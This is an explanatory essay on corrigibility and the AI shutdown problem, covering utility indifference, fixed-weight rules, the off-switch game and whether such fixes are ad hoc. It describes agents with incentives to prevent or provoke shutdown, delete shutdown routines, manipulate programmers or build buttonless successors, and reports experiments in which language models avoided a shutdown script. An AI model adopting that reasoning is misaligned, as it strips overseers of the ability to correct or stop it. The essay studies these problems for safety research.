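# How to judge whether a corrigibility construction is principled or ad hoc

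## The shutdown problem and utility indifference

In AI research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to shut it down or change it. Researchers have tried to produce corrigibility with formal constructions, most of which alter the agent's utility function or its decision rule. Critics have called several of these constructions ad hoc, meaning roughly that the key part is a patch that removes one known failure and has no other support. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the constructions are meant to achieve and how they work. The oldest, utility indifference, is simple enough to work through with small numbers.

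### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The standard model of a goal-directed agent comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of choosing means to ends. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better, and a probability function gives the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, it would choose a guaranteed utility of 6 over an even chance of 10 or 0, which has an expected utility of 5.

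The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. This is harmless with one utility function but becomes a nuisance when two have to share a scale.

Nothing in the model refers to survival, but Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. The best known of these is self-protection. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the argument using a chess machine. If the machine's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any simple goal, except what Omohundro calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference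 site Arbital, adds that the agent needs no separate goal of survival. An agent that makes paperclips resists being switched off because it predicts fewer paperclips once it is off.

That gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't settle how often that reason would prevail. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the usual argument is too quick on this point. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. Staying on could serve one goal and still be a bad choice given all of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to a formal argument by Turner and colleagues about what an agent would do under most rearrangements of the values it places on outcomes. The objection is that behaviour under most rearrangements tells us little about how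 the agent will behave with its actual values.

Experiments on language models have not settled the question either. In one that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced that to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team strengthened the instruction and told three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion over which instruction took priority.

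These doubts weaken the prediction that advanced agents will resist shutdown. They do less to weaken the case for studying constructions, because a designer who can't rule out a goal that favours staying on still wants a method that works whatever the goal is.

### What "corrigible" asks for

The usual definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, and it covers a good deal more than an off-switch. They ask for at least four properties:

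1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The fourth property implies that a corrigible agent may build other agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

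Corrigibility is a lot to formalise at once, so Soares and colleagues reduced it to the shutdown problem, in which the only correction is a button that stops the agent. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley notes that this is narrower than corrigibility, which also requires an agent to let people modify it and to repair the shutdown button.

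A weak system is easy to shut down, since any programmer can write code that halts a program at the press of a button. Shutdown becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling that code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. Adding a shutdown routine without changing the agent's goals doesn't help much because, according to Arbital, an agent able to edit its own code would have a reason to delete the routine. The early constructions therefore change the utility function to try to make shutting down the highest-scoring option.

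### Three steps and two utility functions

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. First the agent takes an action, a1. Then the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, from which it can tell whether they pressed it. Finally the agent takes a second action, a2. For each possible first action, the agent has probabilities for what it will observe. Manipulation is possible because some first actions make a press more likely and others less likely.

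For every combination of first action and observation, the agent works out which second action would maximise its utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will make those second choices.

Utility indifference combines two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at specifying what they want the agent to do. They want a shutdown button because U_N may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a U_S, but admit this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery at once, but if it first dismantled everything it had started, it would have to stay active for hours or days.

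The task is to join U_N and U_S into one utility function, U, that meets five desiderata. In plain words:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
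5. Apart from all this, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues say more than once that they do not expect to install literal buttons in real agents by these techniques. They chose the shutdown problem as a toy model, small enough to analyse completely, in the hope of learning how to avert the incentives to deceive and manipulate that an agent would have by default. They thought the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like a combination of two utility functions. A construction in this setting is therefore mainly a contribution to theory, and any engineering use would come much later, if at all. This matters when someone calls a construction a hack, because a theorist may learn very little from a patch that would be acceptable in a working machine.

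### The naive combination

The obvious way to join the two functions is to score the agent by U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. Suppose for simplicity that U_S assigns a fixed value to shutting down after a press and a smaller value to anything else. The size of the fixed value doesn't affect behaviour under U_S alone, since only the order of the two values counts, but it matters a great deal once U_S shares a scale with U_N.

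Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The default action is worth 10 under U_N if no press follows, and it leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. The second action is worth 9 in that case but lowers the chance of a press to 0.1. For example, the agent might spend some effort reassuring the programmers or locking the door to the room with the button. The third action is also worth 9 if no press follows, but it raises the chance to 0.9. The last three columns give the expected utility of each action for three possible values of shutting down.

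| First action | Worth without a press | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Cause the press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

When shutdown is worth 0, the agent prevents the press, because its expected utility of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 exceeds the default action's 0.5 × 10 = 5. When shutdown is worth 20, the agent causes the press, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 exceeds the default action's 15. The default action has the highest expected utility only in the middle column.

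Soares and colleagues regard an agent that seeks its own shutdown as potentially very dangerous. Programmers press the shutdown button when an agent behaves badly, so if the agent cannot press the button itself and the reward for shutdown is high enough, its best plan may be to do something harmful on purpose to make them press it.

Their first two theorems generalize this. Theorem 1 covers any first action that gives up some U_N to make a press less likely. The agent prefers that action to the default if shutting down is worth less than a certain threshold. In the example the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75, where 9 is what the preventing action is worth, 0.5 is the default action's chance of no press, 1 is the U_N given up, and 0.4 is how much the action lowers the chance of a press. Theorem 2 covers actions that give up some U_N to make a press more likely, which the agent prefers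 if shutting down is worth more than a threshold, here 10.25. If shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the button alone.

With these numbers the designer has some room for error, but only because manipulation carries a fairly large utility penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the penalty approaches zero, the value of shutdown has to exactly match what the agent could get without a press.

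The same results hold outside the case of machines with shutdown buttons, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives them from casino bets. Suppose a red box and a blue box each hold $100, and a coin toss decides which one you get. The casino offers to raise your chance of getting the red box from 50% to 75% if you let it take $10 out of the blue one. Accepting would lower your expected winnings from $100 to $97.50, so it is better to refuse. Paying to shift the odds is worthwhile only when the boxes hold different amounts.

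Thornley's theorems show that the problem also arises for agents that are not strict expected utility maximisers. The theorems assume six conditions, one of which is that the agent has no preference about attempts to manipulate the button as such. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. Thornley also shows that agents with even a little patience will in some cases sacrifice something early to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

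### Utility indifference

The middle column of the table suggests a repair. If the value of shutdown equals the most the agent could get under U_N without a press, the agent has no reason to interfere. But this works only if the programmers know that figure when they build the agent and the figure never changes. If they fix the value at 10 and the agent then comes into money, the default action might be worth 50 and the other two 49. Preventing the press would then yield 45.1, compared with 30 for the default. If the agent's prospects instead collapse, to 2 for the default and 1 for the others, causing the press yields 9.1, compared with 6 for the default. The value of shutdown therefore has to change with the agent's own expectations.

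Utility indifference adjusts the agent's utilities so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The idea goes back to Armstrong's 2010 technical report *Utility indifference*, which Arbital credits as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. Armstrong imagined an AI of uncertain motives and a person with a finger on a detonator. Normally the AI would have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defected. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would most likely leave all three alone, because a plan without that extra step is easier to carry out. Setting the utility of the explosion equal to the utility of defection would have the same effect, but that would require knowing the utility the AI assigns to defection. Armstrong remarks that anyone who knew this would want to set it to zero or minus infinity immediately.

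His method needs no such knowledge. It uses a random event with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement, and wires one result to the explosives. It then groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world with the explosive result by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds with the other result. If those averages are 2 and 10, every world with the explosive result gains 8. The two sides then have equal averages, and the ranking of worlds within each side stays the same. Armstrong proves that until the event happens, an agent with these adjusted utilities makes the same decisions whatever the probability of either result. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) later adapted the idea to agents whose utility functions change.

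Soares and colleagues carried a variation on this technique over to the three-step model, with a button in place of the quantum event and two different utility functions on the two sides. Their U equals U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a1) if there is one. The compensation term f(a1) is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the utility the agent expects under U_N, given that it has taken action a1 and no press follows. The other expression is the utility it expects under U_S if a press does follow. The first part is a bonus that, if a press occurs, gives the agent the utility it would have expected without one, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the utility the agent expects under U_S, which removes any reason to cause a press. *Human Control* (2023) calls the result "a carefully tuned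 compensatory reward".

In the earlier example, if the agent expects 3 under U_S after a press, whichever first action it took, then f is 10 − 3 = 7 for the default action and 9 − 3 = 6 for the other two. The default action then brings 10 whether or not there is a press, since 3 + 7 = 10, and the others bring 9 either way. The default action wins, and the chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 don't affect the comparison. If the programmers had put U_S on another scale, so that the agent expected 100 from it, f for the default action would be −90 and the total would still be 10, so the arbitrary scale no longer distorts the agent's choice.

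The definition avoids circularity because f depends only on the first action. What the agent expects under U_S does depend on its second action, which depends on U, which contains f. But by the time the agent chooses its second action, f is a fixed amount added to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent can therefore work out its second action from U_S alone and then compute f.

The same observation proves that, after a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would (Theorem 3). If shutting down is worth 3, carrying on is worth −5, and f is 7, the totals are 10 and 2, so the agent shuts down, as the first desideratum requires.

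Theorem 4 shows that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected U_N given no press. For each first action, U has the same expected value with a press as without one, so the probability of a press does not affect the action's overall expected value. The agent therefore will not give up any U_N merely to change that probability, so it no longer has an incentive to take the manipulative actions in Theorems 1 and 2.

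By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed the button wouldn't be pressed. If the button isn't pressed, the agent continues to act like a U_N maximiser. The *Pedagogical Guide* also illustrates this with a casino game. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, knowing that the attendant will then adjust the blue box to match the red one. Your best choice is to put all $100 in the red box, as though the coin were certain to give you red.

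In a longer interaction, with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. The compensation can also go in more than one place. The formula above compares a press with no press. *Indifference utility functions*, a short note on switching an agent from one utility function to another, instead compares a successful switch with a failed one, both after a press.

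Soares and colleagues did not present the construction as a solution. Theorem 3 shows that it meets the first desideratum, and Theorem 5 shows that it meets the fifth on one reading of "otherwise". Theorem 4 covers only manipulation that lowers the agent's expected utility under U_N. These results leave room for two failures, both of which Soares and colleagues describe. The construction does not preserve shutdown behaviour in the systems the agent builds or turns itself into, and it rewards the agent for managing the news, that is, for arranging to have the shutdown button pressed when things go badly.

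## What it means to call a shutdown fix ad hoc

Some alternatives to utility indifference do not use a compensation term. An Arbital article calls two of them ad hoc hacks and explains why. It does not apply the phrase to utility indifference, although other critics have made similar complaints about it.

### Two rules that Arbital calls hacks

One of the rules gives the two utility functions fixed weights, however likely the button is to be pressed. Before anyone has pressed it, the agent scores each action as 0.75 times the utility it expects under U_N if no press follows, plus 0.25 times the utility it expects under U_S if one does. The three actions from the earlier table are worth 10, 9 and 9 without a press. If shutting down is worth 0, they score 7.5, 6.75 and 6.75. If it is worth 20, they score 12.5, 11.75 and 11.75. The default action wins by 0.75 in both cases, so the agent has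 no reason to interfere with the button, and nobody has to work out the right value for shutdown.

Arbital objects to how the rule gets this result. An agent with fixed weights uses its real probabilities for everything except the button. If the programmers announce that they will press it in a minute, the agent will raise its estimate of a press to nearly 1 but keep planning as though it were 0.25.

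The other rule, simplified from a proposal by the researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, is meant to keep the fixed probability accurate. The agent looks for an action that is best when the chance of a press is fixed at some number and that also produces that chance. In the table, the default action qualifies because it beats the other two when the chance is fixed at 0.5, and taking it leaves the chance at 0.5. Preventing the press doesn't qualify, because the default action would still be better with the chance fixed at 0.1. Arbital calls this rule a hack too, relative to the normal idea of acting on a utility function.

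In both cases, the Arbital article gives general reasons to expect trouble before it describes particular failures, such as an agent that uses the button to try to change the odds of unrelated events. A special case in the calculation might interfere with Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities based on evidence. It might also make the agent dynamically inconsistent, so that it makes plans it will later want to abandon. For the second rule, the article adds a suspected lack of reflective stability, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself might not keep the rule.

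Someone who calls a shutdown fix ad hoc is therefore saying that the rule departs from the general theory exactly where the known failure was, and predicting that this departure will cause problems elsewhere. One could accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

### Coolers, symptoms and patches

Soares and colleagues make a related complaint about penalties. Suppose the programmers leave the agent's goals alone but subtract utility whenever it deceives them, blocks access to the button or builds another agent without a button. The agent may still gain by misleading them, so it has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues argue that programming a machine to search for ways to harm us is already a mistake, even if we expect the search to fail. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating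 element to compete with the heating coil, when the sensible response is to redesign the toaster. They want an agent that never has the incentive to resist.

It isn't obvious how this comparison applies to utility indifference. The compensation term is added to cancel an incentive, which makes it seem a lot like a cooler. But the agent acts on its total utility, and with the compensation included, it has no reason to give anything up to change the chance of a press. An agent with penalties still has such a reason whenever it can find a method the penalties don't cover. On this reading, utility indifference removes one incentive that penalties only obstruct, though it does so by balancing two quantities.

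A commenter on the Arbital article has a broader objection, which would apply even if utility indifference worked perfectly. The commenter had understood the point of studying corrigibility to be that it should follow from some kind of intellectual humility, which we don't yet have a model of. In the commenter's view, utility indifference does not address humility and deals only with "some of the symptoms of the underlying issue". The commenter sees two more natural ways to get the desired behaviour. One is a principled treatment of an agent's uncertainty about what it ought to value. The other is for the agent to adopt its users' own preferences about when it should shut down or change. The commenter thinks both would probably work if we could solve the rest of the problem of controlling AI.

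Soares and colleagues had conceded part of this. They wrote that the system would ideally somehow understand that it might be flawed, but nobody was close to formalising that, so it seemed wise to begin with the incentives to deceive and manipulate. They thought uncertainty over the utility function was unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. The disagreement is therefore partly about which research is likely to address the underlying problem, and showing that utility indifference removes a particular incentive wouldn't resolve it.

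*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reprints parts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had hoped that someone would find "a deep fix instead of just a patch that would later break". The text uses arithmetic to explain the difference. Somebody who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to say what would make a good set of training examples for addition, or how to test whether a machine has learned it. A special exception that suspends an AI's usual problem-solving whenever its programmers want to correct it would be similarly limited. MIRI expects such exceptions to be much more fragile than a unified set of dispositions.

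### Ad hoc rescues in science

Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s about when it is legitimate to save a theory from evidence against it. Karl Popper held that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it is not independently testable, meaning that it has no testable consequences apart from the facts it was meant to explain. He did not want to ban all such hypotheses, and he allowed some exceptions in a later passage quoted in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* (Votsis, 2016).

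Votsis also shows that Popper's condition is easy to get round. Suppose someone explains lightning by saying that Zeus throws thunderbolts when he is angry, and then adds that objects near the ground fall with an acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined hypothesis has a testable consequence unrelated to lightning, but it is just as ad hoc as before. Votsis thinks the problem with many ad hoc hypotheses is that their parts are disjointed, like those of Frankenstein's monster.

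In the late nineteenth century, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that bodies contract as they move through the ether, which would explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Einstein called the hypothesis ad hoc, and Popper used it as his example. But it had a further testable consequence, which an experiment by Kennedy and Thorndike later refuted. Schindler (2018) recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that Popper had to concede the hypothesis was testable.

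Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories built around a common core. A programme is progressive if changes to its theories predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that other people have already found. Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc: it may predict nothing new, its new predictions may be unconfirmed, or it may not be part of the programme's plan for developing its theories. The third is closest to Arbital's complaint, since a rule can remove a failure without being a natural development of expected utility theory.

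Jarrett Leplin's 1975 analysis is more demanding. According to Leplin, an ad hoc hypothesis has no other evidence, no other applications and no independent theoretical support. The theory it rescues must also have other, connected problems, and a satisfactory solution to any one of them must help solve the rest. This is a general version of the objection about symptoms. If resistance to shutdown, deception and resistance to modification all come from one source, a fix that helps only with shutdown doesn't address that source. However, Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, sees no reason why an ad hoc solution can't be purely local, and Schindler points out that Leplin's condition could never apply to a theory with only one known problem.

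On Schindler's own account, which is the most useful one here, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it rather than its negation. A particular number in the hypothesis is also ad hoc if nothing in those theories favours it over another number. Schindler illustrates this with Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28 and 47 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemaic astronomers accounted for this by stipulating that the centre of each planet's epicycle, the small circle on which it moved, always lay on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in their theory gave a reason for this. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear further from the Sun than these limits.

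On this account, a hypothesis is less ad hoc when it has more and stronger theoretical support. Schindler doubts that any prominent scientific theory is entirely free of ad hoc assumptions, but rejects some writers' conclusion that judging a hypothesis ad hoc is a matter of taste. Schindler argues that otherwise anyone could patch any theory at will, and scientists would have no rational way to choose between the results.

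Smid considers a solution ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or has no good explanation behind it, provided that it is reasonable to demand both a diagnosis and an explanation. For example, in 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who believes that all bread nourishes could respond that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village at that time. This is true but explains nothing. A better response is that the bread contained ergot, a poison, and that poisoned bread doesn't nourish.

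### From hypotheses to designs

Any correct theory of bread has to exclude the poisonous loaves in Pont-Saint-Esprit, so excluding them can't by itself make a theory ad hoc. In the same way, any adequate construction has to make the agent shut down after the shutdown button is pressed, even when continuing would score higher on U_N. A critic who objects only that the agent treats the button differently from other objects is objecting to the task. It is more useful to ask whether anything apart from the known failure explains the form of the exception.

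Schindler's point about numbers also applies here. Nothing in expected utility theory or the agent's situation favours a weight of 0.25 over one of 0.1 or 0.4. The compensation term in utility indifference is different, because the agent's expectations determine its size once we require the agent to expect the same utility with and without a press. A defender still has to justify that requirement by explaining why a well-designed agent should be indifferent to the press, beyond the fact that indifference stops it from interfering.

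Other parts of the philosophy apply less well to designs. A hypothesis is supposed to be true, and scientists can't control whether it is. The Higgs mechanism in particle physics has several features that the rest of the theory doesn't explain, including particle masses that physicists have to put in by hand. In Schindler's view, these features remained just as ad hoc after the Higgs particle was discovered, but physicists should accept the mechanism because it fits the facts. A construction doesn't have to fit facts in this way, because designers choose how the agent works. If one part of it is arbitrary, they can look for another design.

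A second difference makes the charge of being ad hoc more serious for designs than for scientific theories. Uranus does not respond to what astronomers add to their theories, but an agent that understands its own code may respond to a mismatch between a special rule and the rest of its goals, for example by deleting the rule. A lack of coherence, which in science is mainly a reason for doubt, can therefore itself cause an agent's design to fail.

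The charge is also easy to confuse with other criticisms, such as that a design is unsafe. An ad hoc fix may be safe, while an agent that maximises U_N has no special cases and may well fight to stay on. Arbital gives a subtler example from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. One standard method, Q-learning, values each state by the best next state the agent could reach from it, so interrupting a Q-learner doesn't teach it to avoid interruptions. Another method, SARSA, learns from the rewards the agent actually receives, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. Armstrong and Orseau repaired SARSA by treating interruptions as a special case. The Q-learner needs no repair, but only because it can't represent being interrupted, and Arbital doubts that a generally intelligent agent would have the same limitation.

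Whether a fix is ad hoc is also separate from how complex it is. "Except the bread in that village" is shorter than the explanation involving ergot, and a pair of fixed weights is simpler than a compensation term that changes with the agent's expectations.

Inventing a fix in response to a failure doesn't count against it either. Adams and Le Verrier proposed the existence of Neptune in the 1840s because Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Given the irregularities, the theory itself provided a good reason to expect another planet. Schindler argues that the proposal was never ad hoc and says there is no evidence that astronomers at the time thought it was, although philosophers have often presented it as an ad hoc rescue that became respectable when astronomers found the planet.

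The naive combination of U_N and U_S is a similar case in the shutdown problem. An agent that cares only about U_N has a reason to delete an added shutdown routine, because the routine doesn't match its goal. The combination addresses this specific failure by changing the goal so that the agent wants to shut down after a press. This needs no special case in the calculation of expected utility, because a utility function may depend on any feature of an outcome, including whether someone pressed a button. An agent with the combined function would also want its successors to have it. So the fix is principled, even though, as the table showed, the agent may still try to prevent or cause a press.

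### Five tests and the form of a verdict

The complaints and accounts above suggest five tests. No source lists them, and the reasons for them come from remarks and arguments across the literature.

1. A general theory of agency gives a reason for the fix, beyond the fact that it removes a known failure.
2. The fix does not depend on quantities that designers must tune by hand so that one incentive cancels another.
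3. An agent able to rewrite itself or build successors would choose to keep the fix.
4. The fix holds in situations that its designers did not foresee.
5. When critics produce new counterexamples, the fix survives them, or its defenders can repair it in a way that its own principles suggest.

The first two bear most directly on whether a fix is ad hoc. The others check for problems that critics expect an ad hoc fix to cause. A fix can have those problems for other reasons, so finding them is evidence that it is ad hoc, but not proof.

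A construction can pass each test, fail it, or pass it on a named premise. The third verdict is necessary for cases like the naive combination, which passes the first test on the disputed premise that expected utility theory is the right theory for the agent. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that the theory's axioms describe neither people nor language models well, and that building them into a toy problem may make it unsolvable. Another replies that they are the best available axioms for rational agents, and that we don't discard Newton's predictions because his theory has gaps. Once the premise is named, both commenters can agree on what the construction achieves if it is true. Naming the premise also fits Smid's explanation that people may disagree about particular cases because they differ over which explanations it is reasonable to demand.

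### Whether it matters if the fix works

An engineer might say that an ad hoc fix is fine as long as the agent shuts down. Schindler's view of science gives this some support. On that view, scientists should avoid ad hoc hypotheses, other things being equal, but may accept one when the only theory that fits the facts contains it. Max Planck introduced the quantisation of energy ad hoc to account for the radiation of hot bodies, and physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that would justify it. Likewise, if the only construction that worked contained an ad hoc special case, refusing to use it would be foolish.

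It is hard to know whether a shutdown fix works. MIRI argues that an AI too weak to overpower people is in a different situation from one that could, so tests of the weak one can't settle how the strong one will behave. MIRI compares this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. If nobody can safely test the important cases, confidence about them has to come from understanding why the fix works. When the only evidence for a fix is that it removed a known failure, there is little reason to trust it beyond that failure.

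This reply is only as strong as the theory behind the fix. MIRI itself says that any inference from weak AI to superintelligence relies on an untested theory of how minds change in between. A critic in the comments goes further and argues that the problems in MIRI's toy models had so far had little effect on how language model agents behaved, and that experiments that seemed to confirm those problems had other explanations. Another commenter answers that a model's behaviour in an obviously artificial test is weak evidence of what it would do in a real situation. If that is right, such tests are weak evidence either way about whether a patch works.

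A proof would be better than either kind of evidence. If someone proved that a patched agent would shut down in every situation it could meet, the engineer would be right to stop worrying about where the patch came from. But the proof would have to cover situations in which the agent can edit the patch, and to hold for the agent people actually build.

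## First test: does the fix follow from a general theory of agency?

### Marking the premises

The test needs a precisely stated theory of agency, usually expected utility theory. The evaluator tries to derive the shutdown behaviour from the theory's axioms, adding premises where needed, then marks every premise that mentions the shutdown button and any that nobody would have added if there were no button.

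A marked premise doesn't rule out a fix, but the premise needs support from elsewhere. One way to check for that support is to ask whether someone who had never heard of the shutdown problem would have a reason to accept it. In utility indifference, for example, one marked premise is that the agent must expect the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed.

Two other approaches come closer to deriving the fix from a general theory of agency. The off-switch game keeps all of expected utility theory and makes the agent uncertain about what it should want. Elliott Thornley's approach gives up one of the theory's axioms.

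### Deference in the off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

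Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected utility of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off gives 0. A human who knows what the action is worth and makes no mistakes will allow it only if it is worth +10. Waiting for the human to decide gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the better of the two alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The margin is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the human would allow the action (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss from cases where the human would block it (here 0.4 × 20 = 8). A robot that is 95% sure of the +10 still prefers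 to wait, though only by 1, since acting gives 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and waiting gives 9.5.

*The Off-Switch Game* compares its reasoning to I. J. Good's well-known theorem on the value of information. Good showed in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser who is certain to update its probabilities correctly can never expect to do worse by learning something for free before it chooses (Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). The theorem applies to doctors ordering scans as much as to robots with off switches, so it is the kind of outside support that the first test requires.

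The robot defers only because the human's decision is evidence about whether its action is good. With a rational human, the robot expects to be switched off when its action is bad, which serves its goal because it shares that goal with the human. If lightning tripped the switch with probability 0.4 regardless of the action's value, waiting would give the first robot an expected value of 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, which is worse than switching itself off. The robot that is 95% sure would get 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.1 by waiting, compared with 8.5 by acting.

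The off-switch game needs no special rule for the button. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give three principles behind games of this kind: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Someone designing a household assistant might adopt all three without thinking about shutdown. The first principle is the demanding one. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the game's result applies only to an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The off-switch game therefore passes the first test, assuming that problem has been solved.

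### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the proposed action is good or bad. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10 rather than −20, waiting gives 0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20, which is 9.5 − 10.5e. Acting still gives 8.5, so the robot waits only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 0.095. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

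| Confidence in the +10 | Best alternative to waiting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch off: 0 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 95% | Act: 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 99% | Act: 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.020 |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate. A robot with no doubt defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a flaw. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

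Making the robot very unsure of everything strengthens its reason to wait, but also makes it worse at its job. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Neth argues that human error undermines the guarantee altogether. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. The expected utility is 40 if he books straight away and 40.5 if he first asks a perfectly reliable Alice. But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth can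 construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident in the booking.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring to someone isn't the same as learning from them. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good and the human errs 10% of the time, then after the human says no, the robot is still 68% sure, and going ahead has an expected utility of about 0.4. The robot would willingly hear the human's answer but would then act anyway. Waiting means accepting the answer, which has an expected utility of 8.45, compared with 8.5 for acting. The value of information therefore gives the robot a reason to listen, but it needs a further premise about the human's reliability to have a reason to obey.

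Neth also doubts that real agents would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent designed to be especially careful about worst cases may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Even for an ordinary expected utility maximiser, the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of error, and any such chance means that it should refuse to learn in some situations.

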